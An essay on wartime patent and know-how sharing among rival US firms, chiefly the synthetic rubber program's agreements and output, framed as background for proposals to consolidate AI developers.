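# How wartime governments made rival companies share research, and what it implies for AI

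## Why competitors keep research apart, and what powers governments had in wartime

During the Second World War, the American and British governments got competing companies to share patents, production methods and research results in a handful of fields, including synthetic rubber, penicillin and jet engines. The terms and results varied by field. Gross and Sampat (2020) noted in *Organizing Crisis Innovation* that policymakers had invoked the American wartime effort when calling for urgent research on problems as different as clean energy and artificial intelligence. Several writers have since proposed bringing the companies that train the most capable AI models into one state-backed program. How strongly the wartime record supports such a plan depends on how sharing affected research at the time. Sharing may have sped up the work, weakened the incentive to invent, or sped up the work early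 in a program and weakened the incentive later.

Companies have an ordinary commercial reason to keep research from their competitors. Suppose one company can make a chemical cheaply, another can purify it, and an army needs the pure product within the year. Together they could supply it. But each would still know what the other had told it after the war, when they would be competitors again, and neither can be sure of getting something of equal value in return. They can't easily sell the information either, because a buyer cannot judge a production secret until he has seen it, and by then he has little reason to pay.

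Managers also worried about the size of the postwar market. Fowler Hamilton, who ran the National Defense Section of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, believed the heads of large American corporations were patriotic enough but feared what wartime expansion would do to their markets after the war (*Utilization of the Sherman Act and the Price Emergency*, 1942). His job inclined him to look for restriction. The risk of prosecution by his division gave firms another reason to hold back, because a court could see an agreement among rivals as a conspiracy under the Sherman Act, the antitrust law of 1890, even if the agreement was useful to the army.

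### Patents, know-how and people

A patent publishes a description of an invention and gives its owner the right to stop others from using it. Because the description is already public, a government that wants a second factory to use the invention only has to override that right, which it can do by statute. Know-how is the practical knowledge of how to make something work, such as how fast to heat a mixture or what to do when a batch spoils. Companies usually keep it secret, and some of it has never been written down. A government can order a firm to hand over its drawings, but it has no good way to tell whether an engineer has explained everything he knows. An unwilling engineer can comply with every order and still leave a rival's plant idle for months. Companies share know-how by visiting each other's plants, answering questions and lending staff, which they have to be willing to do.

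Officials at the time knew that patent rights and know-how were different things. In *Cartels*, Wendell Berge (1946), who headed the Antitrust Division at the end of the war, accused the German chemical combine I.G. Farben of obtaining both the German patent rights and the essential know-how for the most important American advances in synthetic rubber, while giving up no significant detail of its own know-how. Berge was a prosecutor making his case to the public, so his sweeping claim deserves some caution. Still, any company has reason to fear that a partner will honor every term of a patent agreement and withhold the essential know-how.

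Governments could try to get around this by pooling research or merging programs. Pooling gives rivals access to one another's patents, know-how or results, but they remain separate organizations and each can still hold know-how back. Merging combines rival programs into one organization under one director. This should make know-how easier to share, because the people who have it answer to the same person, but if the director picks the wrong method, no other program is trying the right one.

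The United States already had a model for pooling, though it covered only patents. In 1917, under government pressure, its aircraft makers agreed to cross-license their patents so that disputes over the Wright and Curtiss inventions would not hold up military production.

### Using the patent first and paying afterwards

The government's power over patents also predated the First World War. An act of 25 June 1910 (U.S. Congress, 1910) allowed patent owners to sue for "reasonable compensation" if the government used their inventions without a licence. They could sue in the Court of Claims, the federal court for money claims against the United States. In *Crozier v. Krupp* (1912) the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the government could take property and pay later, provided the owner had an adequate and reasonably prompt way of getting the money.

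In March 1918 the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Cramp & Sons v. Curtis Turbine Co.* that the 1910 act did not protect a private shipbuilder that had put patented engines into naval vessels. Within seven weeks the Acting Secretary of the Navy wrote to the Senate that manufacturers, facing injunctions and punitive damages, had become reluctant to take contracts. Congress amended the act on 1 July 1918, after which patent owners had to sue the United States for "reasonable and entire compensation" rather than the firm that had built the goods.

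An inventor could wait years for compensation after the government used his patent, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Richmond Screw Anchor Co. v. United States* (1928) shows. Melchior Lenke had patented a pivoting beam for hoisting cargo. The beam weighed about 1,300 pounds, compared with 3,300 for older ones, and contractors had installed 810 of them for the government by the start of 1919. Lenke complained to an army supply base in Brooklyn on the last day of 1918, but this led only to what Chief Justice Taft called "a fruitless correspondence". More than nine years later, after Lenke had assigned the patent, the Court sent the case back so that a lower court could determine how many beams the 1918 act covered and what a fair royalty would have been. Part of the delay came from a side question about who owned the claim.

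On 31 October 1942 the U.S. Congress (1942) extended the system. Any use of a patent by a contractor or subcontractor, with the government's authorization or consent, now counted as use by the United States. If the head of an agency thought the royalties a firm already paid under a licence were excessive, he could give notice and, after at least ten days, set a lower rate. The licensor could respond and, if he still objected, sue the government for the difference, but he could not sue the licensee. The basic rule remained in force after the war, and the Congressional Research Service, CRS (1989), quoted it from the federal code in much the same words.

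This was about as fast as a patent power could be. A department could order the goods immediately, even if lawyers then argued about the price for years. But Lenke's beam was a piece of steel on pivots, which a competent workshop could copy after seeing one. The power was less useful for a chemical process that only its developers could make work, because a right to sue in the Court of Claims did not bring those people to a rival's plant.

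The same limit applied to the enemy's patents. The Alien Property Custodian, whose office dated from October 1917, was a federal official who could take over foreign-owned property. *U.S. Alien Property Custodian patent documents* (White, 2007) reports that the government used these powers in the First World War to seize mostly German property, including 12,000 patents. The office was revived in March 1942. Its *Annual Report for the Period March 11, 1942 to June 30, 1943* distinguishes property it had "vested", meaning that the Custodian took title, from property it only supervised. Leo Crowley, the Custodian, told Roosevelt that he would hold more than 50,000 patents by the end of the year. According to a wartime press report, *Foe Patents Go to U. S. Plants*, the White House announced that he would sell none of them and would license them to any legitimate manufacturer, with priority for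 war uses.

That is something like a compulsory pool of other people's inventions, open to every American firm. A licensee got permission and a printed specification, but couldn't consult the German chemists who knew what the specification left out, because they were on the other side of the war.

### Permission to cooperate

American firms willing to work together needed antitrust clearance, an official assurance that the government would not prosecute them for cooperation it had requested. Attorney General Robert Jackson set up the procedure in a letter of 29 April 1941 to the two main defense agencies, the price office and the Office of Production Management. In January 1942 the War Production Board (WPB) replaced the Office of Production Management and took over the arrangement. The WPB directed American industrial output for the rest of the war.

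Jackson's letter, which Hamilton reproduced, set out the procedure. The agency, not the industry, decided whether it needed a committee of companies and how to choose it. The committee could collect information and make recommendations, but it could not set policy for the industry or pressure anyone to comply. If the agency wanted companies to act, it first had to clear the general character of the plan with the Justice Department. It then wrote to each company separately, and its own general counsel had to approve each request. A company that complied with the request in good faith would not be prosecuted. Jackson reserved the right to seek a court order against any practice that proved to be against the public interest and that firms continued after notice. By early 1942 a WPB official presided at every committee meeting, and complete minutes were kept.

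Most uses of this channel had little to do with research. Agencies used it to save cork, tin and chrome, to cut automobile output and to spread contracts among small manufacturers. In October 1941 Jackson's successor, Francis Biddle, extended it to small firms that wanted to combine their machinery and bid jointly for contracts, and groups formed in Toledo, Ypsilanti, Queens and elsewhere. Makers of household washing machines did the same nationwide. Hamilton's list has one item that closely resembles a pool of inventions, a cross-licence of certain patents among aircraft companies. By 1941 officials had tested the channel on dozens of subjects, most of which didn't require any company to give away a secret.

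Jackson's letter was a promise by one department, so it could not stop a private competitor from suing, and Jackson had reserved the right to seek a civil injunction. The U.S. Congress (1942) removed both risks on 11 June 1942, in section 12 of an act otherwise about small business. If the chairman of the WPB certified in writing that an act or omission, done at his written request or with his written approval, was "requisite to the prosecution of the war", nobody could bring a prosecution or a civil action over it under the antitrust laws or the Federal Trade Commission Act. The chairman had to consult the Attorney General first but did not need the Attorney General's consent.

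Congress required the Attorney General to publish every certificate in the Federal Register and to report to Congress at least every 120 days. The chairman could withdraw a certificate at any time, but a firm that had relied on it kept its protection for what it had already done. The power was to lapse six months after the war unless Congress or the president ended it sooner. The WPB closed on 3 November 1945, according to the U.S. Code (2011), and Congress repealed section 12 on 25 July 1947, according to the U.S. Code's *Small Business Mobilization Act* (2012). The U.S. Code still contains a comparable immunity for voluntary agreements among firms, under the Defense Production Act of 1950.

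Clearance removed one reason for refusing to share, but a company that preferred to keep its methods to itself could still do so without legal risk.

### Research contracts and public plants

The government paid companies to do new research. In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, persuaded Roosevelt to create the National Defense Research Committee, which decided at the outset to contract research out rather than do it itself. A year later Roosevelt placed the committee within the larger Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Bush also led and which took on medicine as well. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, counted over 2,500 contracts and more than $536 million in spending by the end of the 1945–46 fiscal year. A contractor agreed to investigate a stated problem and report by a given date,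 but chose its own methods. Contractors often started work on a letter of intent, weeks before signing the contract.

The committee's original patent clause, later known as the short form, let the government alone decide whether to patent an invention made under the contract and who would own it. Several firms objected almost at once and refused to sign. Irvin Stewart, OSRD's executive secretary, explained their reasons with some sympathy in an account that Gross and Sampat quote at length. The committee wanted companies to take their best people off their own problems and put them to work on the government's, at cost. The companies had already spent years and a good deal of their own money building know-how in the same lines of work. An invention made under contract might be a small adaptation of an earlier one, or something the company would eventually have developed by itself. Yet the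 government could bar the company from using it and license it to a competitor.

After long negotiation, the committee produced the long form. The contractor now had the first right to patent. It had to report every invention and give the government an irrevocable, royalty-free licence for military, naval and national defense purposes. If the contractor chose not to file for a patent, the government could, and the contractor then got a free licence. The committee had wanted a licence for all government purposes but failed to get it.

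OSRD reserved the short form for work where the government supplied much of the equipment, staff and training, such as radar at MIT, and for medical research, where scientists already disliked patents. Contracts on atomic fission began on the long form and switched to the short form once a bomb seemed possible.

The refusals are useful evidence on the incentive to invent, because companies would not start work until they knew who would own the results, even though the government was paying the costs. The dispute began with the committee's early contracts, before the United States entered the war, and the same firms might have been more willing to compromise in 1942. But the government gave way and the concession stayed in force for the rest of the war, which suggests that Bush's officials did not expect patriotism alone to secure the companies' cooperation.

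Neither clause made firms pool their research, and the long form protected the inventing firm's commercial market from its rivals. OSRD shared results in other ways. Its medical committee held meetings of investigators and circulated progress reports, while its weapons divisions, for security, told one another only what the work required. When it was very uncertain how to solve a problem, OSRD deliberately paid for several competing approaches, which is hard to reconcile with the common picture of wartime science as a single merged effort.

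Public money for plants addressed the worry about postwar overcapacity, because the government would be left with any idle factories it owned. The U.S. Congress widened these funding powers in the same act of June 1942. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation, the federal lending agency, could now lend to any business for any purpose it judged advantageous to national defense, and could buy shares in a business if the Secretary of Commerce asked. A new Smaller War Plants Corporation, with $150 million in capital, could build or buy plants and lease or sell them to small firms.

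Large companies often ran government-owned plants on cost-plus-fee terms, meaning the government repaid the firm's costs and added a fixed fee. Ownership also gave the government leverage over know-how, because it could require the operator to explain how the plant worked as a condition of the job. The federal rubber program depended on this kind of ownership.

### The quarrel over prosecutions

Officials in Washington disagreed about how much of this cooperation was safe. Hamilton argued the antitrust side. By mid-1941 some 56 corporations held almost three quarters of defense contracts by value, and he thought the people who ran such firms would find it hard to give up their old goals of restricted production and high prices. He accepted industry committees that worked under the clearance procedure, but he feared that huge war contracts gave the largest firms the power to squeeze out smaller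 competitors, and that only antitrust enforcement would check that power. He could point to Britain, where *The Economist* had complained in June 1940 that the government recruited its wartime controllers from the trade associations of the industries they were to control, and that the established rings had then failed to deliver enough tanks and aircraft. This was a single polemical article, written in the month France fell, but it described what the Antitrust Division wanted to avoid.

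The Division's investigators also reported collusive limits on the output of aluminum, magnesium, tungsten carbide, optical instruments and synthetic rubber, several of them tied to agreements with German companies. Thurman Arnold, who ran the Division from 1938 to 1943, pursued such arrangements aggressively. Margaret Graham's *The Unintended and Enduring Consequences of Antitrust Enforcement on Knowledge-Dependent Companies, 1938-1982* describes an attack on technology sharing that officials had previously tolerated because they thought expensive research needed scale. A company that read the indictments could reasonably conclude that it should avoid exchanging research with rivals.

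Production officials objected to lawsuits over past conduct because preparing for trial took managers and engineers away from building plants. It is less clear that the clearance procedure, which did not cover past conduct, slowed anyone down. John Lord O'Brian, who was on the production officials' side as general counsel of the Office of Production Management, told the Attorney General in September 1941 that the procedure had worked "efficiently and satisfactorily".

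The two sides settled that on 20 March 1942 in a joint letter to Roosevelt from the Attorney General, the Secretaries of War and the Navy, and Arnold. The Attorney General would review each antitrust case with the relevant secretary. If they disagreed, the secretary could defer the case by stating in writing that it would seriously interfere with the war effort, and the Attorney General could appeal only to the president. The signatories promised to ask Congress to extend the time limits for bringing suit, so that deferred cases could still go to court later. They also promised to publish each decision and never to delay a case of fraud against the government. Roosevelt approved, and warned against using the war as "a means of avoiding just penalties for any wrongdoing".

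The letter and section 12, which followed in June, shifted much of the power over antitrust decisions from the Justice Department to the military secretaries and the WPB chairman. In April 1941 a plan needed the Justice Department's approval. By the summer of 1942 the secretaries could postpone a prosecution and the chairman could rule one out, while the Attorney General could object, publicize his objection and wait. It is hard to say whether this increased output, because Hamilton gave no figure for production lost to cartels and the joint letter gave none for production lost to lawsuits.

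In this quarrel, Arnold objected to companies exchanging technology to divide markets, but he was quite ready to make them share it more widely. According to Graham, the firms that signed Arnold's consent decrees, which are negotiated settlements with the force of a court order, understood that they could no longer withhold key technologies from competitors. Prosecution could therefore also open up patents, even without the owner's goodwill. On 25 March 1942, five days after the joint letter, the Division filed its case against Standard Oil of New Jersey over synthetic rubber, together with a consent decree the company had already accepted.

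## How the American synthetic rubber agreements were made

Standard Oil of New Jersey was at the center of the American rubber program, though it neither made nor used rubber, because it claimed the basic patents on the synthetic rubber that the government came to rely on for tires. Japan captured Singapore in February 1942 and soon held almost all the rubber-growing areas of Southeast Asia, which cut off 97 percent of the United States' natural rubber supply, according to *Rubber Famine* (2025). The government needed a new industry within about a year, and no single company knew how to do every part of the work.

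The government's main synthetic rubber was GR-S, which its German developers had called Buna S. *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee* (Conant, Compton and Baruch, 1942) divided its manufacture into three stages: making butadiene, making styrene, and polymerizing the two, or linking their molecules into long chains. Before the raw rubber can be used in a tire, a manufacturer must compound it, by mixing in carbon black and other ingredients, and vulcanize it, using sulfur to tie the chains together so that the rubber keeps its shape.

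Different companies controlled each stage of production. Butadiene can be made from petroleum, natural gas or alcohol, and Standard, Shell, Phillips Petroleum and the engineering firm Universal Oil Products had competing processes for making it from petroleum and natural gas. Chemical companies such as Dow and Monsanto made styrene. The four largest tire makers, Firestone, Goodrich, Goodyear and United States Rubber, ran the first polymerization plants and had their own compounding recipes, which they kept secret and mostly could not patent.

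*Synthetic Rubber* (1959), which the economist Robert Solo wrote for the Senate's patent subcommittee, reconstructs how these companies reached their agreements. Much of its evidence on Standard comes from a memoir by Frank Howard, who directed the company's research and negotiated its foreign patent deals, so the company's motives appear largely as Howard wanted people to see them.

### What Standard got from I.G. Farben

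Standard went to I.G. Farben for a way to make gasoline. American oil companies feared an oil shortage in the 1920s, and I.G. had a hydrogenation process that turned coal into liquid fuel. Under agreements signed between 1927 and 1929, Standard gave I.G. 546,011 of its own shares and received control of the process outside Germany. Each company also agreed to stay out of the other's main business, with an exception for I.G.'s oil production in Germany.

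Standard and I.G. both had an interest in making chemicals from oil, so they formed a joint company, Jasco, to test and license such processes. The partner that originated a process took five eighths of it, and the other took three eighths. I.G.'s early rubber work used coal and limestone, so the arrangement didn't cover it. When I.G.'s chemists learned to make butadiene from oil products, the work came under Jasco, and Standard acquired a three-eighths share. I.G. later developed Buna S. Howard recalled that an I.G. director then proposed selling the invention to the British and Dutch interests that controlled natural rubber, who would have paid to keep it off the market. Howard opposed the idea.

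For a time the partners exchanged know-how as well as patent rights. *A. Donald Green and Willard C. Asbury* (1985), a joint interview with two former Standard engineers, describes how this worked. Green visited I.G. in 1933 and talked freely with the chemists on ten to fifteen projects, while his host, the German engineer Paul Baumann, wrote up each conversation so that Green would have an accurate record. The exchange had gaps. At Baton Rouge, Standard was trying out a German process that used an electric arc to make acetylene, an early step towards butadiene. Green's team found that carbon black came through with the gas, which the Germans had not mentioned. The Americans learned to wash it out with oil and told Baumann how.

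Green was recalling events from half a century earlier, and Baumann had been one of his best friends. Even so, his account is hard to reconcile with Berge's accusation that I.G. gave up no significant detail of its know-how. The accusation fits 1940 better. Standard was then disclosing all the details of its research on butyl, a different rubber that two of its chemists had invented in 1937, while I.G. refused to release any information about its polymerization units for Buna. By then I.G. answered to the Nazi government on such matters.

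Standard and I.G. had formally ended their partnership in September 1939, just after the war began. Standard took full rights to the joint patents in the United States and the British and French empires, and I.G. took the rights in the rest of the world. Standard therefore owned, or believed it owned, the American rights to I.G.'s synthetic rubber, but I.G. would no longer explain how it made the rubber.

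The deal also left Standard with processes it did not want to develop. One made butadiene from alcohol and competed with Standard's own petroleum methods. In May 1942, as farm-state senators demanded to know why the program used so little grain, Standard's president, William Farish, offered this process to the Secretary of Agriculture royalty-free for the duration of the war. He admitted that the company had no commercial experience with it. Solo concluded that no one in the United States had properly tested the method, although German industry had relied on it. This could have happened without Standard suppressing anything, since it had bought a large bundle of patents and other companies had little reason to spend money on a competitor's process.

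### A company that Standard would control

In January 1940 Standard proposed a single company to develop synthetic rubber in the United States. The new company would hold the basic patents and do the research. Standard would own 51 percent of the common stock and offer the rest to the tire makers. It might later sell some of its shares to oil or chemical companies, but it would never let the tire makers take control, because it suspected they wanted synthetic rubber mainly as a threat to hold down the price of natural rubber. The plan was close to a merger, with the largest patent owner in charge.

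The Army and Navy Munitions Board gave Standard a letter endorsing the idea but offered no money. Within three months Standard dropped the plan, ostensibly because it might not survive an antitrust suit. Attorney General Jackson did not set up his clearance procedure until a year later, so the company had no official promise, and Arnold seems unlikely to have given one. Howard had earlier refused Goodyear an exclusive licence because it would alienate the other tire makers, and Solo pointed out that they had just as much reason to fear Standard holding exclusive power.

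Standard next suggested a cross-licence among all the patent holders, with most of the royalties going to itself. This too came to nothing. Meanwhile, it licensed and enforced its patents as usual. Firestone and United States Rubber had taken licences for Buna S. Goodrich and Goodyear preferred their own rubbers, which Standard regarded as versions of another of its patented products. Standard sent them formal notices of infringement, even during the emergency of 1941, and offered them Buna S licences. All four companies eventually made Buna S. Standard was choosing a product that would give it an outlet for petroleum, though a government planner might also have wanted the whole industry on one rubber.

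By then the money was coming from the federal government, which would own all the plants. The companies would build and run them for their costs plus a fee. In July 1940 an official committee had proposed capacity for 100,000 tons of synthetic rubber a year. Jesse Jones, the federal loan administrator, doubted the need and cut the figure to 40,000 that November, and his agency did not commit to that amount until May 1941. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, work had not begun on any of the essential butadiene plants. The target rose to 400,000 tons in January 1942 and towards 700,000 in March.

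Jones ran the program through the Rubber Reserve Company, the federal corporation that signed its patent agreements. The Secretary of Commerce (1942) told Congress that the Reconstruction Finance Corporation owned all the stock in the company and ran the company with its own directors and staff. These directors and staff were bankers who knew how to negotiate a price but had to rely on others to judge whether one chemical process was better than another.

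Standard's bargaining position weakened in the spring of 1942. On 25 March it accepted the consent decree in Arnold's antitrust case. That same month Arnold told a Senate committee under Harry Truman that the cartel between Standard and I.G. had caused the rubber shortage, and that Standard had kept butyl from the armed forces to reserve it for its own profit. Farish and Howard denied everything. According to Green and Asbury, Howard thought the company should never have agreed to the decree. The Alien Property Custodian also seized the Buna patents as German property, rejecting the transfer of September 1939, but Standard continued to claim them.

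A company in that position had much less to sell, since a court might find that it did not own the patents. In 1943 Standard gave Rubber Reserve a free licence for the life of its Buna S patents. Rubber Reserve could pass on permanent free licences to anyone who took part in the war program and licensed their own patents in return. This last condition is called a grant-back, which requires a licensee to license its own inventions to the licensor or the pool. The pressure on Standard probably helped produce these terms, but it may not explain all of them, because Solo's summary implies that the company had already agreed to free Buna S licences in December 1941, before the suit.

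### Two plans the government passed over

Officials began to settle the patent question in earnest after Pearl Harbor. They could not predict which inventions the new plants would need or what those inventions would be worth. One option was to seize every relevant patent and pay later, but Solo thought the companies would have strongly resisted, and officials needed their help to build and run the plants.

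Another option was to require every participant to pool its patents at once and let arbitrators set the royalties later, once experience had shown what each contribution was worth. This seems fairer than guessing their value in advance, but opponents objected that no company would know what its patents would earn and that the government would take on a debt of unknown size.

Rubber Reserve negotiated a separate agreement for each stage of manufacture. Where it paid for patents, it generally set a fixed maximum royalty per pound for all the patents used and left the companies to divide the money, which made its own bill certain. It also required any firm that wanted repayment for research to license the resulting inventions to Rubber Reserve.

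These were pooling agreements, but in February 1942 officials at the Office of the Petroleum Coordinator, which organized the oil industry for the war, proposed something closer to a merger. They wanted to treat the refineries as one stock of equipment and skilled workers. They would rent or buy machinery, move it between sites, and send half-finished materials between plants under a central plan that would also include small refiners. They claimed the scheme could yield about 200,000 tons of butadiene a year. It had to be run by a body that understood refining, and Rubber Reserve would not give up its authority to one. The dispute lasted for months, while the spare refinery capacity the scheme relied on was disappearing.

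### The terms

The five main agreements differed most in how they handled know-how. The table gives their terms as Solo reported them.

| Agreement | Parties | Royalty | Channel for know-how | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buna S exchange, 19 December 1941 | Standard and the four big tire makers | None for Buna S licences | A committee of the five companies | Rubber Reserve could pass information to other operators that shared theirs |
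| Butadiene, 1942 | Oil and chemical companies, with Rubber Reserve | Ceiling of 1/8 cent a pound | The technical adviser; direct exchange between some oil companies | Licences on "reasonable" terms, no worse than others received |
| Styrene, 4 March 1942 | Oil and chemical companies, with Rubber Reserve | Ceiling of 1/8 cent a pound on government orders; 5 percent of the price on other sales | The technical adviser | The same rates for new operators of government plants while the agreement lasted |
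| Butyl, 15 May 1942 | Standard and Rubber Reserve | None during the war; afterwards 5 percent of net sales, falling to 4 and then 3 as total output grew | Standard, for reasonable payment | Licences through Rubber Reserve; postwar buyers of plants owed Standard a free grant-back |
| Tire compounding, 3 July 1942 | The four big tire makers and Rubber Reserve | None | A committee bound to secrecy | Rubber Reserve could release information to a manufacturer that needed it and gave its own in return |

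The date of the butadiene agreement is uncertain. Solo's text gives 5 September 1942, but a 1950 White House report by John Steelman, which Solo quotes in a note, gives 5 February 1942. February is more likely, because Steelman gives the same date for a supplementary agreement among the oil companies, and because the styrene agreement, which has much the same structure, followed in March.

The ceiling on patent royalties for butadiene was $1,250 per million pounds, which Rubber Reserve paid to the producer however many inventions its plant used. The producer kept the money if it had used only its own process, but a rival whose process it had used could claim a share. The technical adviser would try to settle any dispute. If that failed, the dispute would go to an arbitrator whom both sides accepted or a senior judge chose. At this rate, 100,000 short tons of butadiene would cost the government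 $250,000 in royalties, a small sum for a program of this size. However, the arrangement also gave producers a reason to avoid their rivals' patents.

No one ended up using the arbitrators. Standard, Shell, Phillips and Universal Oil Products divided most of the butadiene money among themselves. They and two engineering firms, M. W. Kellogg and Lummus, had made the supplementary agreement, under which the oil companies licensed one another without royalty and exchanged information directly. A newcomer could get a licence if Rubber Reserve asked for one, but it had to license its own patents back without charge and pay a royalty. The rate was 1/8 cent a pound on government orders, 3/16 cent on government orders after the general agreement ended, and 3/8 cent on butadiene for its own use or for other customers. The styrene companies found it harder to agree, and Standard went to court to force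 a settlement with Dow and Monsanto.

The agreements were vaguer about the postwar period. They said that a buyer of a government plant should get the necessary rights on reasonable terms, but Solo thought the guarantees of reasonable terms were almost worthless. He was more forgiving about the haste. Rubber Reserve wanted plants running, and the agreements let a new operator start work without first negotiating with every patent owner.

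### Going through Dr. Weidlein

The committee of Standard and the four tire makers worked well enough while no one else was involved. All five knew the field, so each could guess what the others might have learned, and each had something to trade.

Most companies in the butadiene and styrene agreements had to request information from each other through the technical adviser, Edward Weidlein. A company could not search another's files, so it first had to learn that the other company had a particular piece of information, and then justify its request. Weidlein could pass on what he thought "necessary or desirable" and withhold the rest. New producers often did not know what to ask for, though established ones might.

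Weidlein was also the first mediator in patent disputes. He worked part-time as director of the Mellon Institute in Pittsburgh and part-time as a consultant to Rubber Reserve, where for some time he had been the entire technical staff. The system depended on his knowing what dozens of engineers in rival plants had discovered each month. No one person could know all that, so a more energetic adviser could not have done much better.

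Compounding caused the worst trouble, because every manufacturer of rubber goods would soon have to work with an unfamiliar material. In June 1942 the rubber branch of the WPB brought together experts from several companies to plan a training program and began preparing a primer. Dr. Rogers, an official of the branch, later told a presidential committee that his colleagues then discovered that the four big tire makers had put their compounding research under a secrecy agreement with Rubber Reserve. He said his colleagues persuaded Rubber Reserve's president to write to the companies on 4 August, telling them they were free to disclose whatever each owned independently. Men from United States Rubber replied that no one could now separate what a company had found out for itself from what it had learned in the pool.

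Rogers then asked Rubber Reserve to transfer the whole agreement to the WPB. The president of Rubber Reserve consented, and the tire makers sent four patent lawyers. Rogers wanted to admit every tire manufacturer, but he gave up that demand after eight hours of argument, and the lawyers went to draft the transfer. That evening Stanley Crossland, another Rubber Reserve official, refused to sign. Crossland said the committee existed to study how compounding affected the making of the rubber. Later in August, Firestone reported that the companies would release general information, but nothing specific to tires and tubes.

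Rogers told only one side of this, and he conceded that he had never sent Crossland a particular document to approve. Crossland had offered to let two WPB men sit on the committee if they kept its secrets. Rogers declined because he couldn't use secret information in a training program. The lawyers also had to worry about wartime patent rules that restricted the disclosure of inventions. Rogers guessed that 99 percent of what compounders needed to tell one another had nothing to do with patents.

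The exchange that helped the big four also made it harder for them to share with anyone else. Before July each company could have decided for itself what to tell a smaller manufacturer, but afterwards its knowledge was mixed with its rivals', so it needed their agreement or Rubber Reserve's. Rogers's office, which controlled the supply of experimental Buna S, finally decided to provide it only to companies that reported back what they learned from it.

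Inventors outside the program had even less success. Eugene Houdry, a well-known catalyst specialist, offered Rubber Reserve a process for making butadiene from butane, a component of natural gas. Crossland could only suggest it to Phillips, which already had its own butane process. When senators asked Jones what he would do if the Publicker company of Philadelphia brought him its claims for a Polish alcohol process, he replied, "I would not believe it." In April 1942 the 700,000-ton program relied almost entirely on petroleum and natural gas, and alcohol was to supply only 40,000 tons of butadiene. In May, after Senate hearings under Guy Gillette of Iowa, officials found a large surplus of alcohol and raised that figure to 220,000 tons.

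### Arnold's charges and the Soviet offer

Arnold thought this was the work of insiders. In a memorandum of July 1942, he alleged that key officials had connections with Catalytic Research Associates, a patent combine that Standard, I.G., Shell and five other companies had agreed to form a week before war began in Europe. According to Arnold, these officials had decided every dispute between experts in Standard's favor and had given work to outsiders only under public pressure. He also said they had chosen untested ways of making butadiene and rejected alternatives that needed smaller amounts of scarce material. He reported that finished plants at Goodyear and Goodrich were running at 10 percent of capacity because they lacked butadiene.

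Arnold had just sued Standard, so he had a case to defend, and he admitted that his evidence for outside control was circumstantial. The membership lists give him some support. Four of the six firms in the oil companies' supplementary butadiene agreement had belonged to the combine, all but Phillips and its partner Lummus. But any list of large firms expert in catalysts would have looked much the same. Arnold's main recommendation was to have experts with no ties to the Standard group check the program, which he argued would be worth doing even if his conclusions were wrong.

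Solo read the same record more leniently. He wrote that the big companies dominated the program because they had created it when no one in government would, and that they deserved credit for doing so. But he worried that nobody in the government could judge their advice. The companies' engineers were competent and presumably honest, yet their opinions followed their employers' interests. He found no case of a Standard engineer preferring Houdry's process, or of an engineer from Sun Oil, which backed Houdry, preferring Standard's. Rubber Reserve bargained hard over royalties and fees but left the choice of technology to the companies.

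Solo's explanation accounts for most of what Arnold described without assuming bad faith. It also covers cases where no American competitor stood to gain, such as the Soviet offer of February 1942. Soviet factories had been making large amounts of synthetic rubber for about ten years, and Moscow proposed a full exchange, with experts, blueprints and production data. Rubber Reserve passed the offer to Weidlein, who shelved it. According to the Justice Department, his reason was that the American program was already fixed. He later said that American companies were better at blending rubber anyway, that people in the industry had been "a little dubious", and that an exchange might have made it harder to get the industry's cooperation. Jones testified that he had never heard of any plan to turn to the Russians.

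Weidlein may have been right about the companies. They had agreed to show their methods to a few American rivals under rules they had helped to write, but not to a foreign government. Soviet rubber also differed from Buna S, so the exchange might have helped more with making butadiene from alcohol than with the rubber itself. An American mission did not go to the Soviet Union until December 1942, when the American processes were settled and relations between the allies had soured. Rubber Reserve reported that the mission learned nothing of material use, but that is weak evidence of what the same visit might have achieved in February.

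By the summer of 1942 Congress had lost patience, and on 22 July it passed a bill to set up an agency, independent of the rest of the executive branch, to make rubber from farm alcohol. Roosevelt vetoed it on 6 August and appointed a committee of three: the financier Bernard Baruch as chairman, and the presidents of Harvard and MIT, James Conant and Karl Compton. This committee heard Rogers, Houdry's supporters and the advocates of making rubber from grain.

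Conant and colleagues reported on 10 September. They calculated that military and other essential needs up to the start of 1944 would exceed the supply of natural rubber by 211,000 tons, even with no new tires for private cars. They blamed the delays on indecision, conflicts of authority, clashes of personality and the early neglect of known alcohol processes, and said no one had satisfactorily explained the failure to ask for Soviet help. They wanted a single Rubber Administrator with full authority over the program, a planned capacity of about 1.1 million tons of all synthetics, and no more changes of process. Their plan included one more plant using an alcohol process, but the administrator could cancel it after six months.

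The committee did not examine the patent agreements. No company had complained about royalties that the government was paying, and Baruch and his colleagues cared mainly about how much rubber the plants could deliver in 1943.

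## What the rubber program produced, and what became of its research

*The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine*, by the economist Field (2025), estimates that American plants had made about 1.34 million long tons (of 2,240 pounds each) of synthetic rubber by the end of the war. They made little of it in 1943, when Baruch's committee expected the need to be greatest. The committee had called for 596,000 tons of all synthetic rubbers that year, but according to Solo the plants delivered 217,235. They made 181,470 tons of GR-S against a target of 450,000. Butyl had the largest shortfall relative to its target, with 1,373 tons made of the 60,000 planned.

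The plants' main shortage was butadiene. The table uses Solo's figures to compare the capacity the government eventually built with what the plants made, in short tons (2,000 pounds).

| Source of butadiene | Rated capacity | Made in 1943 | Made in 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 220,000 | 129,685 | 361,731 |
| Petroleum and natural gas | 415,500 | 27,750 | 195,874 |
| Total | 635,500 | 157,435 | 557,605 |

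In 1945 output rose to 575,482 tons, enough for about 725,000 long tons of GR-S. The industry that officials had ordered in a panic did work, though about a year later than they had promised. It is harder to tell how much the patent agreements contributed to the delay or the success.

### Why 1943 fell short

Plants using alcohol supplied 82 percent of the butadiene in 1943, although officials had first planned to make almost all of it from petroleum. The first alcohol plant opened in February 1943, and two more followed in July and August. Their process was simpler than the petroleum methods, and foreign factories had already shown that it worked. Rubber Reserve reported little difficulty starting the plants, which ran at up to 213 percent of their rated capacity. By Field's count, the three plants had made three quarters of the program's butadiene by the end of June 1944. He doubts that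 the Normandy landings could have gone ahead that month without them.

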